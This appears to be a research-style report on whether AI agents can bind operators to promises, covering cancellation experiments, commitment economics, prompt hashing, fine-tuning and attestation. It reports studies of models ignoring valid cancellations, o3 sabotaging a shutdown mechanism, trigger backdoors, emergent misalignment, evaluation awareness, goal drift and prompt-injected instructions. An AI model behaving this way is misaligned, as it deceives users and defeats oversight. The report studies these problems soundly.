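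Some smaller models often ignored valid cancellations. Without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B went ahead in 67% of runs after Alice or her delegate had cancelled, and Gemma in 53%. In the transcripts, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few messages later when the condition was met. The larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague with no authority to cancel it directly told it to, slightly more often than gpt-6.1-sol. The written policy largely corrected this in both larger models. It did not stop the smaller ones from ignoring Alice's cancellations, and gpt-6-luna went ahead after a valid cancellation more often with the policy (49%) than without it (21%).

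Most models also let a bystander revive a cancelled promise. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in at least 67% of runs without a policy, and only gpt-6.1-sol usually refused.

To find out what information the models lacked, Wei and colleagues showed them a record of whom each promise was owed to. This reduced unauthorised cancellations in most models but made some more likely to ignore valid ones. Gemma went ahead after a valid cancellation 74% of the time, up from 53%, apparently because the record still listed the promise as open. When the record also showed that Alice had released the agent, the rate fell to 32%.

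The models respected valid cancellations even more reliably when they kept the record themselves. Gemma's failure rate fell to 4% and Qwen3.5-9B's to 6%. Without a policy, however, the models recorded cancellations as valid when they came from people without standing in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those mistaken entries. Combining the record with the policy worked best. The share of episodes gpt-6-luna handled correctly rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with both. The other four models tested this way made smaller gains that could be due to chance.

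These were scripted conversations inside one team, and a sale to an outside customer adds a problem. An operator's policy can give people the authority to cancel promises, so a seller that runs its own agent could let its own staff release the agent at will from what it owes the buyer. The buyer needs to know the cancellation rule before paying and have some assurance that the seller cannot change it afterwards.

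### What a later instance needs

Of the four candidates, only the operator can be expected to last long enough for a buyer to hold it to the promise. A later instance can do the work only if it can find the promise recorded outside the instance that made it. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) proposes a minimum record that a person or a later version of the model could read and revise. The record includes the intended action, its current status, the conditions under which it remains valid, what it depends on, where it came from, when it expires, and a history of changes. For the report sale, it should also include the buyer's name, confirmation of payment, who may cancel, and who made each change.

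Something must also start the new instance on time and give it the record, along with the data and tools it needs to write and send the report. A stored promise may still go unfulfilled. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between intentions that are pending, meaning the system has stored them, those that are ready to act on, and those the system has issued as actions. The seller's promise could be ready at nine the next morning and never be issued as an action, because an episodic instance still has no motive to act on it. The operator can also edit the record or cancel the scheduled job at any time after the buyer has paid.

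## What turns a promise into a commitment

The seller's promise is weak because the operator stays free to edit the record or cancel the job. A seller would gain by giving up this freedom in a way the buyer could check, because the buyer would then pay. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how parties gain credibility by giving up freedom.

### Giving up one's own options

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how a negotiator can make a final offer believable when everybody knows the negotiator could still give way. His answer was to make the offer truly final. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the owner "I won't go higher" achieves little. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total,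 more than the house is worth to them. An owner who has seen the bet can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

The bet has to be visible and irrevocable. Schelling points out that the owner could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so it has reason to accept. Betting with many people would make it expensive to buy them all off. Another solution is to bet with a third party whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

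Other devices in the essay take the choice away. A time lock stops a bank's staff from opening the vault under threat, and some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. Under a Yale rule, instructors could not change a grade once it was recorded, which protected them from student pressure.

The house-hunter's commitment takes money from the owner, whereas a commitment to deliver the report would benefit both sides. The report seller's position is closer to Schelling's account of threats. Someone who threatens an act that would harm both sides has no incentive to carry it out when the time comes, so they have to change their incentives in advance. The seller has to do the same, because they would otherwise have no incentive to deliver the report when it is due.

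### How clearly the other side must see

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether a commitment keeps its value if the other side sees it imperfectly. In his example, a leader moves first, then a follower, and each chooses S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled competition between firms. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

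| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both moved at once, the leader would choose C, which pays it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower would expect this and choose C too, leaving the leader with 4. If the leader instead moves first and in full view, the follower does best to match it, getting 2 rather than 1 after S and 4 rather than 3 after C. The leader therefore commits to S and gets 5. Like the report seller, the leader is always tempted by the other option, here C, and gains by visibly ruling it out.

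Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader played S will dismiss a C signal as an error and play S regardless. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so it cannot be certain to play S in an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody randomises, has both players choosing C. The leader gets 4, as if it had never moved first. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

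Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players randomise. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-view outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, gave formulas for a nearly identical game, and these also apply to the payoffs above.

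If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. A follower who sees an S signal plays S. A C signal is equally likely to come from an S that the signal misreported, with probability (1 − ε)ε, or a C that it reported correctly, with probability ε(1 − ε). At even odds, the follower does equally well with either move, so it can randomise, and it plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). That leaves the leader indifferent between its own two moves, with an expected payoff of

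5 − ε/(1 − 2ε)

This is 4.99 with 1% noise and 4.875 with 10% noise. The leader keeps almost all of its advantage because the follower still answers a C signal with C about half the time, and that frequency is enough to remove the gain from cheating.

The game also has a second mixed equilibrium, in which the leader gets barely more than 4, so theory alone doesn't guarantee the better outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a method for choosing between equilibria, and it selects the better one for the leader. Huck and Müller had students play the game. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number playing S rose from 3 of 11 to 9 in a ten-round session. Followers mostly believed the signal, answering an S signal with C in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned that they could rely on this.

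The reply to Bagwell extends to many other games, but not all. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that at least one outcome of the game with perfectly observed commitments still holds approximately when observation is slightly noisy, unless the payoffs line up in special ways. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found an exception when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. An operator renting a model from an AI company is in a somewhat similar position to that leader.

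*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure of the leader's move won't check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to stay committed. In Bagwell's game, with only two moves to choose from, spot checks would solve this. If the follower checks half the time and otherwise plays S on trust, the leader gets 5 from S and an average of 5 from C, so it gains nothing by cheating.

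Commitment can therefore survive some noise in the signal, but the noise in these models is random, whereas a seller that means to default would hide its intention on purpose. If a leader who plays C can always make the follower see an S signal, the signal carries no information and both players return to playing C.

### Sending an agent with fixed instructions

If an operator can commit itself at all, it does so through the agent it deploys. Schelling described two ways an agent can help its sender commit. The sender can give the agent instructions that are hard to change, and let the other side see the instructions and how inflexible they are. Alternatively, the agent can have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company has more reason than a motorist to carry out a threat to sue after an accident, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. *Voluntary Commitments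 Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device for the player who sends it, and attributes this idea to Schelling.

In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which players hire agents to play for them under contracts that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else does, and so on. They showed that for any Pareto optimal outcome (one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing), contracts can make that outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player's plan is still the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, which rules out promises that a player would later prefer to break.

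An honest report sale is Pareto optimal, and a simple contract can achieve it. Suppose the seller sets aside the 40 for production and hires an employee who gets a bonus of 5 for delivering the report and nothing otherwise. The employee will want to deliver tomorrow, even though the seller would rather save the money. A buyer who has read the contract can see this and pays, so the seller ends up with 15 instead of nothing.

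An AI agent looks even better suited to the role. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that a principal faces practical limits on the preferences it can induce in a human agent, but can in theory choose an AI agent's preferences flexibly. An operator could train or instruct its agent to put delivery above everything else, but it could also change the agent again once the buyer has paid.

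### Hidden contracts and private renegotiation

If the buyer can't see the employee's contract, its terms can't affect whether the buyer pays. Whether or not the buyer pays, the seller does best with a contract that rewards the employee for not delivering. The buyer works this out and keeps the 60, just as if there were no employee.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that, in general, unobservable contracts do not commit the principal if two conditions are common knowledge. The first is that some contract can get the agent to do what the principal wants, and the second is that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. An operator whose agent follows any instruction comes close to meeting the first condition. The second is harder to apply to software, which has no income to spend.

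Katz shows that a hidden contract may still commit the principal when these conditions fail. Suppose every model the seller could obtain delivered what it promised, regardless of its prompt. The buyer would then have reason to expect delivery without seeing the prompt. This assurance would come from the seller's limited choice of models, and it would disappear as soon as the seller found a way to train a model to break its promises.

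A contract that the buyer has seen can also fail. After receiving the 60, the seller can offer the employee 10 to tear up the contract and forget the report. The employee gains 5 by taking the 10 instead of the bonus of 5. The seller saves the 40 production cost and the bonus, and is 35 better off after paying the 10. Only the buyer, who has no part in this deal, loses. The house-hunter's bet had the same weakness, because the people who could cancel it could profit by doing so.

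Renegotiation is less harmful if the other side sees the result in time. In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, the owners of two competing firms can rewrite their managers' contracts, but the final versions become common knowledge before the managers compete. The contracts still keep their strategic value. Similarly, a seller can revise its terms any number of times before the sale without harming the buyer, who can read the latest version before deciding whether to pay.

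Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) found that when principals announce contracts publicly but can then renegotiate them in secret, the announced contract can retain some commitment value if the agent has private information. This offers little reassurance about software agents, since an operator does not have to bargain with its agent.

### Re-prompting and fine-tuning as renegotiation

In the language of these models, the seller that runs its own agent is the principal and tomorrow's instance is the agent it hires. The contract corresponds to whatever determines how that instance behaves, chiefly its weights, prompt and tools. Changing any of these after the sale has the same effect as paying the employee to forget the report:

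1. The seller publishes a prompt telling the agent to deliver every paid order the next day. The buyer reads it, tries out the agent and finds that it obeys.
2. The buyer pays 60. From now on, the seller is 40 better off if the agent doesn't deliver.
3. Overnight, the operator re-prompts the agent to work only on new orders. Alternatively, it leaves the prompt alone and fine-tunes the model on examples of ignoring old orders, so that the published wording is still accurate but no longer has the same effect.
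4. Tomorrow's instance starts under the new terms and does not write the report.
5. A buyer who foresees the overnight change gives the published prompt no weight and refuses to pay.

A change like this is a secret revision if the counterparty doesn't see it. Replacing the model while keeping the product name would also be a secret revision.

An operator can revise its agent more easily than an employer can renegotiate with an employee, who has to agree and might hold out for more money or warn the buyer. The operator can edit a prompt without anyone's agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models resisted human control, including one in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, but a purely episodic agent has no incentive to resist a change that takes effect only after its episode ends.

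An operator might also change how its agent treats old orders without meaning to, by fine-tuning it for some harmless purpose. Hadfield and Koh mention a comparable case, in which a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code suggested that a user with marital trouble hire an assassin.

### Four tests

These results suggest four questions to ask about any arrangement meant to make a promisor keep its word. The "terms" are whatever the arrangement consists of, such as a prompt, a contract, a deposit or a piece of code.

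1. **Can the counterparty see the terms?** They don't have to be perfectly visible, but checking them has to be cheap enough that the counterparty will sometimes do it. They also have to be clear. Schelling noted that negotiators can wriggle out of commitments by reinterpreting them, and a seller bound to deliver "a report" might send a single page.

2. **Do the terms govern what actually runs?** The delegation results take for granted that the agent plays under the contract everybody has seen. With software, the operator might publish one prompt and load another, or the model might not obey the prompt it has. Hadfield and Koh note that system prompts are generally hidden, and that recent work has challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences which people can steer.

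3. **Can anyone change the terms unseen before the promise falls due?** "Anyone" includes the operator, the company that supplies the model, and any third party with the power to waive a penalty. Seeing a change helps only if the counterparty can still respond to it. A buyer who learns at midnight that the seller has rewritten the prompt is no better off unless there is some way to get the 60 back.

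4. **Does something force performance, or make it pay in the episode where it is due?** Terms can be visible, genuine and fixed, yet say nothing about delivering the report. Timing also matters with an episodic agent. A fine that reaches the operator next month is not part of tomorrow's reward, so it can work only by giving the operator a reason to make the agent deliver. To outweigh the 40 saved by defaulting, the fine has to be more than 40 if the buyer is certain to collect it, and more than 80 if the chance of collecting is one half.

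An arrangement can pass the tests without anyone inspecting the agent. If somebody else holds the buyer's 60 until the report arrives, the seller can keep its prompt secret and revise it every night, because the tests then apply to whoever holds the money. The regular customer who waits for yesterday's report before placing a new order does not need to see the prompt either. That customer relies only on the fourth test and on the agent expecting the new order to follow.

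A bare promise meets none of the four conditions. The buyer can read "I will deliver tomorrow", but can't see the prompt, weights and rewards that will determine what the agent does tomorrow. Nothing connects the promise to the instance that will be running then. The operator can change that instance's instructions at any time without telling the buyer. And nothing makes delivering the report the higher-reward choice when it falls due.

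Storing the promise and telling every instance to carry out the promises on file would let the seller pass the second and fourth tests, provided the model reliably obeys its prompt. The seller would still fail the first test until the buyer could see the prompt and the file, and the third as long as the operator could secretly change them.

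## Publishing the policy and the weights, and how fine-tuning and re-prompting change them

Besides saying "I will deliver tomorrow", the seller could publish its agent's prompt or the model's weights, so that the buyer can judge in advance what tomorrow's instance is likely to do. This would help with the first of the four tests, whether the counterparty can see the terms. It would help less with secret revisions, because the operator could still run something other than what it published.

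### What an operator can publish

The simplest thing to publish is a written behaviour policy, such as a web page stating that the agent delivers every paid order within a day. A buyer can read it easily and quote it in a dispute, but it describes what the operator wants, and the agent may never receive it. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, is more informative because the model receives it in every conversation.

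The same prompt can produce different behaviour in different models, so the operator may also name a dated version of the model. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) specifies that its experiments used GPT-4o-2024-08-06, since OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o. To "pin" a model is to keep using one dated version instead of switching to the newest.

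Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A buyer who has the weights, the prompt and the surrounding code has nearly everything that determines the agent's behaviour, apart from the inputs it will receive and some randomness in how it picks words.

### How a hash commitment works

A seller may have good reasons not to publish its prompt, which might contain trade secrets or the lowest price it would accept. With a hash, it can fix the files now and show them later:

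1. The seller puts the weights, prompt, code and settings into one package, adds a long random number, and runs the package through a hash function such as SHA-256. The result is a string of 64 characters, whatever the size of the package.
2. Before the buyer pays, the seller sends the buyer this string or publishes it somewhere it can't edit.
3. Later, perhaps during a dispute, the seller gives the package to the buyer or to an auditor.
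4. The recipient runs the same function on the package and compares the two strings. If the seller had changed even a comma in the prompt, they would not match.

The random number stops people from working out a short prompt by hashing likely wordings until one matches. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different packages with the same SHA-256 hash, so the seller can't swap in a different package after step 2. But the seller could still publish hashes of two packages and later reveal whichever suits it, so the buyer needs to know which hash applies to the order.

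The package has to cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour, because a seller that hashes only the weights can still change the prompt. The agent's memory files change every day by design, so the package can include the code that updates them but not their future contents.

A matching hash shows that the files are the ones the seller hashed before the sale, but not that the seller ever ran them. A dishonest seller could hash a reliable agent and run a different one, and ruling this out requires separate proof of which software is running. A match also doesn't show how the agent will behave, so somebody has to test it.

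### Testing the agent before paying

A buyer who has the whole package can recreate the promised situation, with a paid order due tonight, and run the agent on it many times. If the agent delivers in k of n runs, the estimated chance of delivery is p̂ = k/n, with a standard error of

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The true rate will usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate. More precisely, a range of 1.96 standard errors either side gives an approximate 95% interval. Suppose the agent delivers in 70% of runs:

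| Runs | Deliveries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| 400 | 280 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

After 20 runs, the buyer can't rule out a true rate of 0.5, at which paying would lose 10 on average. The buyer needs about 100 runs before the whole interval lies above the 0.6 threshold, and would need about 350 for an agent that delivers in 65% of runs. A very reliable agent can be identified in far fewer, because an agent with a true rate of 0.6 or lower would deliver six times in six runs less than 5% of the time.

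These figures apply only if the seller runs the agent the buyer tested. Suppose the tested agent delivers 90% of the time, but there is a chance s that the seller secretly replaces it with one that never delivers. The overall chance of delivery is then 0.9(1 − s), which falls below 0.6 once s exceeds one third. More test runs would improve the buyer's estimate of the 0.9 but not of s.

### What the tests can miss

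The buyer's test also has to resemble the real job. The seller presumably has data that the buyer lacks, because otherwise the buyer could run the agent once and keep the report without paying. The buyer therefore has to test the agent on substitute data. The agent may also treat a test differently from a real order. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found some transcripts where the agent had recognised that it was being evaluated.

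Small differences in context can greatly change how a fine-tuned model behaves. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then checked for "misaligned" answers, meaning harmful or deceptive ones of a kind that developers train models to avoid. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Testing the model only on general questions would not have revealed this.

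Random testing also tends to miss rare failures. If an agent fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will find no failure about 90% of the time. A failure rate that low hardly matters in the report sale, where the buyer needs only a 0.6 chance of delivery, unless the seller can choose when the rare input appears. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word. An agent with such a trigger could pass all the buyer's tests and still default whenever the seller included the trigger in an order.

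Publication has risks for an honest seller too. A buyer with a private copy of the agent can try thousands of messages until one persuades it to send a report without payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so publication could also expose other operators. And if the published prompt allows the agent to accept 45 for a report, no buyer who reads it will offer 60. The seller could publish only the instruction to deliver paid orders, but buyers then couldn't rule out an unpublished instruction that cancels it.

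### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

A prompt change can quickly alter a public product, as happened with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

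xAI's statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, said that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies. xAI did not name the person responsible. It did say that the change had got round its existing review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident that February.

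xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to monitor Grok constantly. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that stores code along with a history of edits, so that the public could comment on every change.

Publishing the prompt on GitHub made Grok's instructions much easier to inspect, but Grok doesn't run on that copy. Someone who gets round the review process can change the live prompt without updating the public one. Users noticed the May change because the replies were strange. They would have been much less likely to notice an instruction to ignore yesterday's orders.

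Soon afterwards, Grok also questioned the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. The prompts were not public when the change happened, so outsiders had little way to check this explanation. The incident also shows that an employee can change an operator's published terms even when the operator means to keep them.

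### How little training it takes to change a model

An operator that keeps its prompt fixed can still fine-tune the model. Most of the evidence on what fine-tuning can undo concerns safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A habit of keeping promises might be more or less durable, but developers would have to instil it by similar methods.

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on just ten examples could undo these refusals, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The method worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, as well as on the open-weight Llama 2. An operator that rents a closed model may therefore be able to change its behaviour without having the weights. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals, as *A Multi-Tiered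 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. To ensure the altered models were still useful, it counted only those that lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74.

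Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93.

### Attempts to make weights resist tampering

If a developer could make some behaviours very hard to train away, a seller could use such a model to bind itself. Hossain and colleagues tested seven published methods for doing this, along with models that other researchers had already hardened. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The best hardened version of Llama 3 reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

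The methods worked better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful, one carefully tuned defence reduced an altered model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength attack. Such a defence might protect a buyer from a seller's careless fine-tuning, but it would not stop a seller determined to remove the behaviour.

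Developers have also tried making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these methods have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. The framework describes tamper-resistant training as promising but so far hard to make robust. Even if nobody could retrain a model, the seller could still change its prompt or use a different model.

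### Narrow training with broad effects

Several groups have measured how far the accidental effects of fine-tuning spread. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

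Later work suggests the effect is less general than these numbers imply. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20% comes from eight questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

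The two groups disagree about how easily developers can prevent broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where the problem appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from training runs on a 32-billion-parameter model that stopping early was unlikely to be enough. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence covers more models, so a careful operator has a reasonable chance of avoiding this kind of accident, though a buyer would still have to know that the operator took that care.

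Dubiński and colleagues found that standard checks can miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told the model to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In a separate experiment, they took models already trained on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but this did not fully remove the misalignment.

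Publishing the fine-tuning data would not be enough to rule out misalignment. In a related experiment, published in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though a buyer reading the data would see only numbers.

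### When instructions conflict

Re-prompting is easier than fine-tuning, and how much it changes the agent's behaviour depends on how closely the model follows its prompt. Developers generally intend the operator's system prompt to take priority over users' requests, and those requests to take priority over text the agent reads in emails or documents. *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer, tested whether models respect this order by giving 32 model configurations 2,323 tasks with conflicting instructions. In one type of task, the system prompt banned a word and the user asked the model to say it.

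The models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases on average, but followed the user over instructions hidden in a tool's output in only 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so a published prompt is a much better guide to some models' behaviour than to others'. A seller's agent might drop an order because of an instruction in a customer's message or a retrieved document, even though nobody had changed the agent's prompt.

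*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found similar variety among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 13% of conflicts. The researchers raised this to 53% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, without changing the prompt or the weights. The result comes from one model and four conflicts over style and formatting, but it shows why a hash needs to cover the code that runs the model.

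The more reliably a model obeys its prompt, the more a buyer can learn about its behaviour from the published prompt, but the more a secret change of prompt will alter that behaviour. Menon and colleagues came close to testing such a change. They had agents manage a simulated share portfolio for 15 rounds with instructions to maximise profit, then rewrote the system prompt to make low carbon emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually carried on maximising profit.

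Their persistence would not help the report's buyer much, because those agents could see 15 rounds of their own earlier behaviour, whereas tomorrow's instance will see only what the operator chooses to show it.

### Drifting away from a fixed goal

Agents can also depart from a prompt that nobody has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues designed the original version of the share-trading simulation for *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) and ran it with four models from 2024. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximising profit, and the agents then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal but contained no order to switch. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the agents finished with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling them that profit was their only goal and that they should completely ignore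 emissions reduced drift substantially.

In another version, agents pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to their main one. They were generally worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 simulations, but in the hardest setting it kept so many old ones that it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. This should worry a buyer, because a seller's agent that defaults on the report also does so by failing to act.

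Newer models drift much less from their assigned goal. Menon and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any of the 2025 models they tested. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. This inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered.

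When an agent relies on stored records, an instance that reads a log in which earlier instances ignored their orders may ignore its own, even if its prompt tells it to deliver. An operator could therefore change the agent's behaviour by choosing which old records to show it, and a hash of the prompt and weights would not reveal the change.

### Promises that outlive a model version

Pinning a dated version of the model protects the buyer from an unannounced upgrade, provided the operator uses that version and the model's developer does not change it. But developers eventually retire old versions. If the seller promises monthly reports for three years, the version the buyer tested may well be retired before the last report is due.

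The buyer's test results then no longer apply. Suppose the current version delivers 90% of the time, and the buyer guesses 30% for an unknown successor. If r is the chance of a replacement before a given report is due, the chance of delivery is

0.9(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.9 − 0.6r

This falls below 0.6 when r is more than one half. A buyer willing to pay in advance for next month's report might reasonably refuse to do so for one due in three years.

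The seller can't preserve the old behaviour just by giving the new version the same prompt or training. In the share-trading simulation, GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure and GPT-5 mini did not. The same insecure-code training had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. The seller would have to test the new version. A cautious buyer would want to test it too, with enough notice to cancel and recover any money paid for later reports.

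If a model's weights are open, the original developer cannot force the seller to stop using it. The seller can keep a copy and run it for as long as suitable hardware is available. The buyer can also keep a copy and use the hash to check that it matches the version the seller originally published.

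## Proving that the published model is the one that answers

A seller can publish a reliable agent and then run a cheaper or less reliable one, because the buyer sees only the text that comes back. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company that offers a model over the internet could save money. It could send requests to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights at lower precision, skip some of the model's layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. If it does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the replies.

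Differences can also arise without any intent to cheat. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different hosting companies, possibly because of their settings and serving software.

Researchers have developed four main ways to check which model is answering.

### Hardware attestation

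Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of which software is running on it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a chip whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version for language models that uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic:

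1. When the server starts, the processor takes a measurement of the software it loads into protected memory. The measurement works like a hash.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
3. The buyer's computer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the one the seller published.
4. The GPU releases the keys for the session only after the attestation passes its checks.

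The measurement covers the software present at launch, so if the weights load later from a separate file, that software has to check the file's hash first. The reply also has to come over a connection whose key never leaves the protected memory. Otherwise, the seller could show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

The signed statement adds almost no delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation did not slow a model already running in protected memory. Protected memory slows the model somewhat, because the server has to make extra copies of data going in and out. This matters less with long inputs and large batches of requests, when the GPU spends more of its time computing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also identified data transfer between processor and GPU as an important source of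 slowdown.

The buyer has to trust the chip manufacturers. As Song points out, the assurance depends on their signing keys, their firmware, and the chips' resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. It also works only on certain chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), a protected processor checks the results from an ordinary GPU before using them, so the buyer no longer has to trust the GPU.

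### Replaying a response and comparing activations

A buyer who has the weights can check a reply without special hardware. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way from its input to its output, and they differ between models even when the text looks the same. A method called TOPLOC uses them as a fingerprint:

1. While the model writes its reply, the seller records the largest activations in the final layer and compresses them into a short code.
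2. The seller sends the code with the reply.
3. The checker runs the published model over the prompt and the reply together. This is faster than writing the reply, because the model can process all the words at once.
4. The checker compares the two sets of activations, allowing for small rounding differences.

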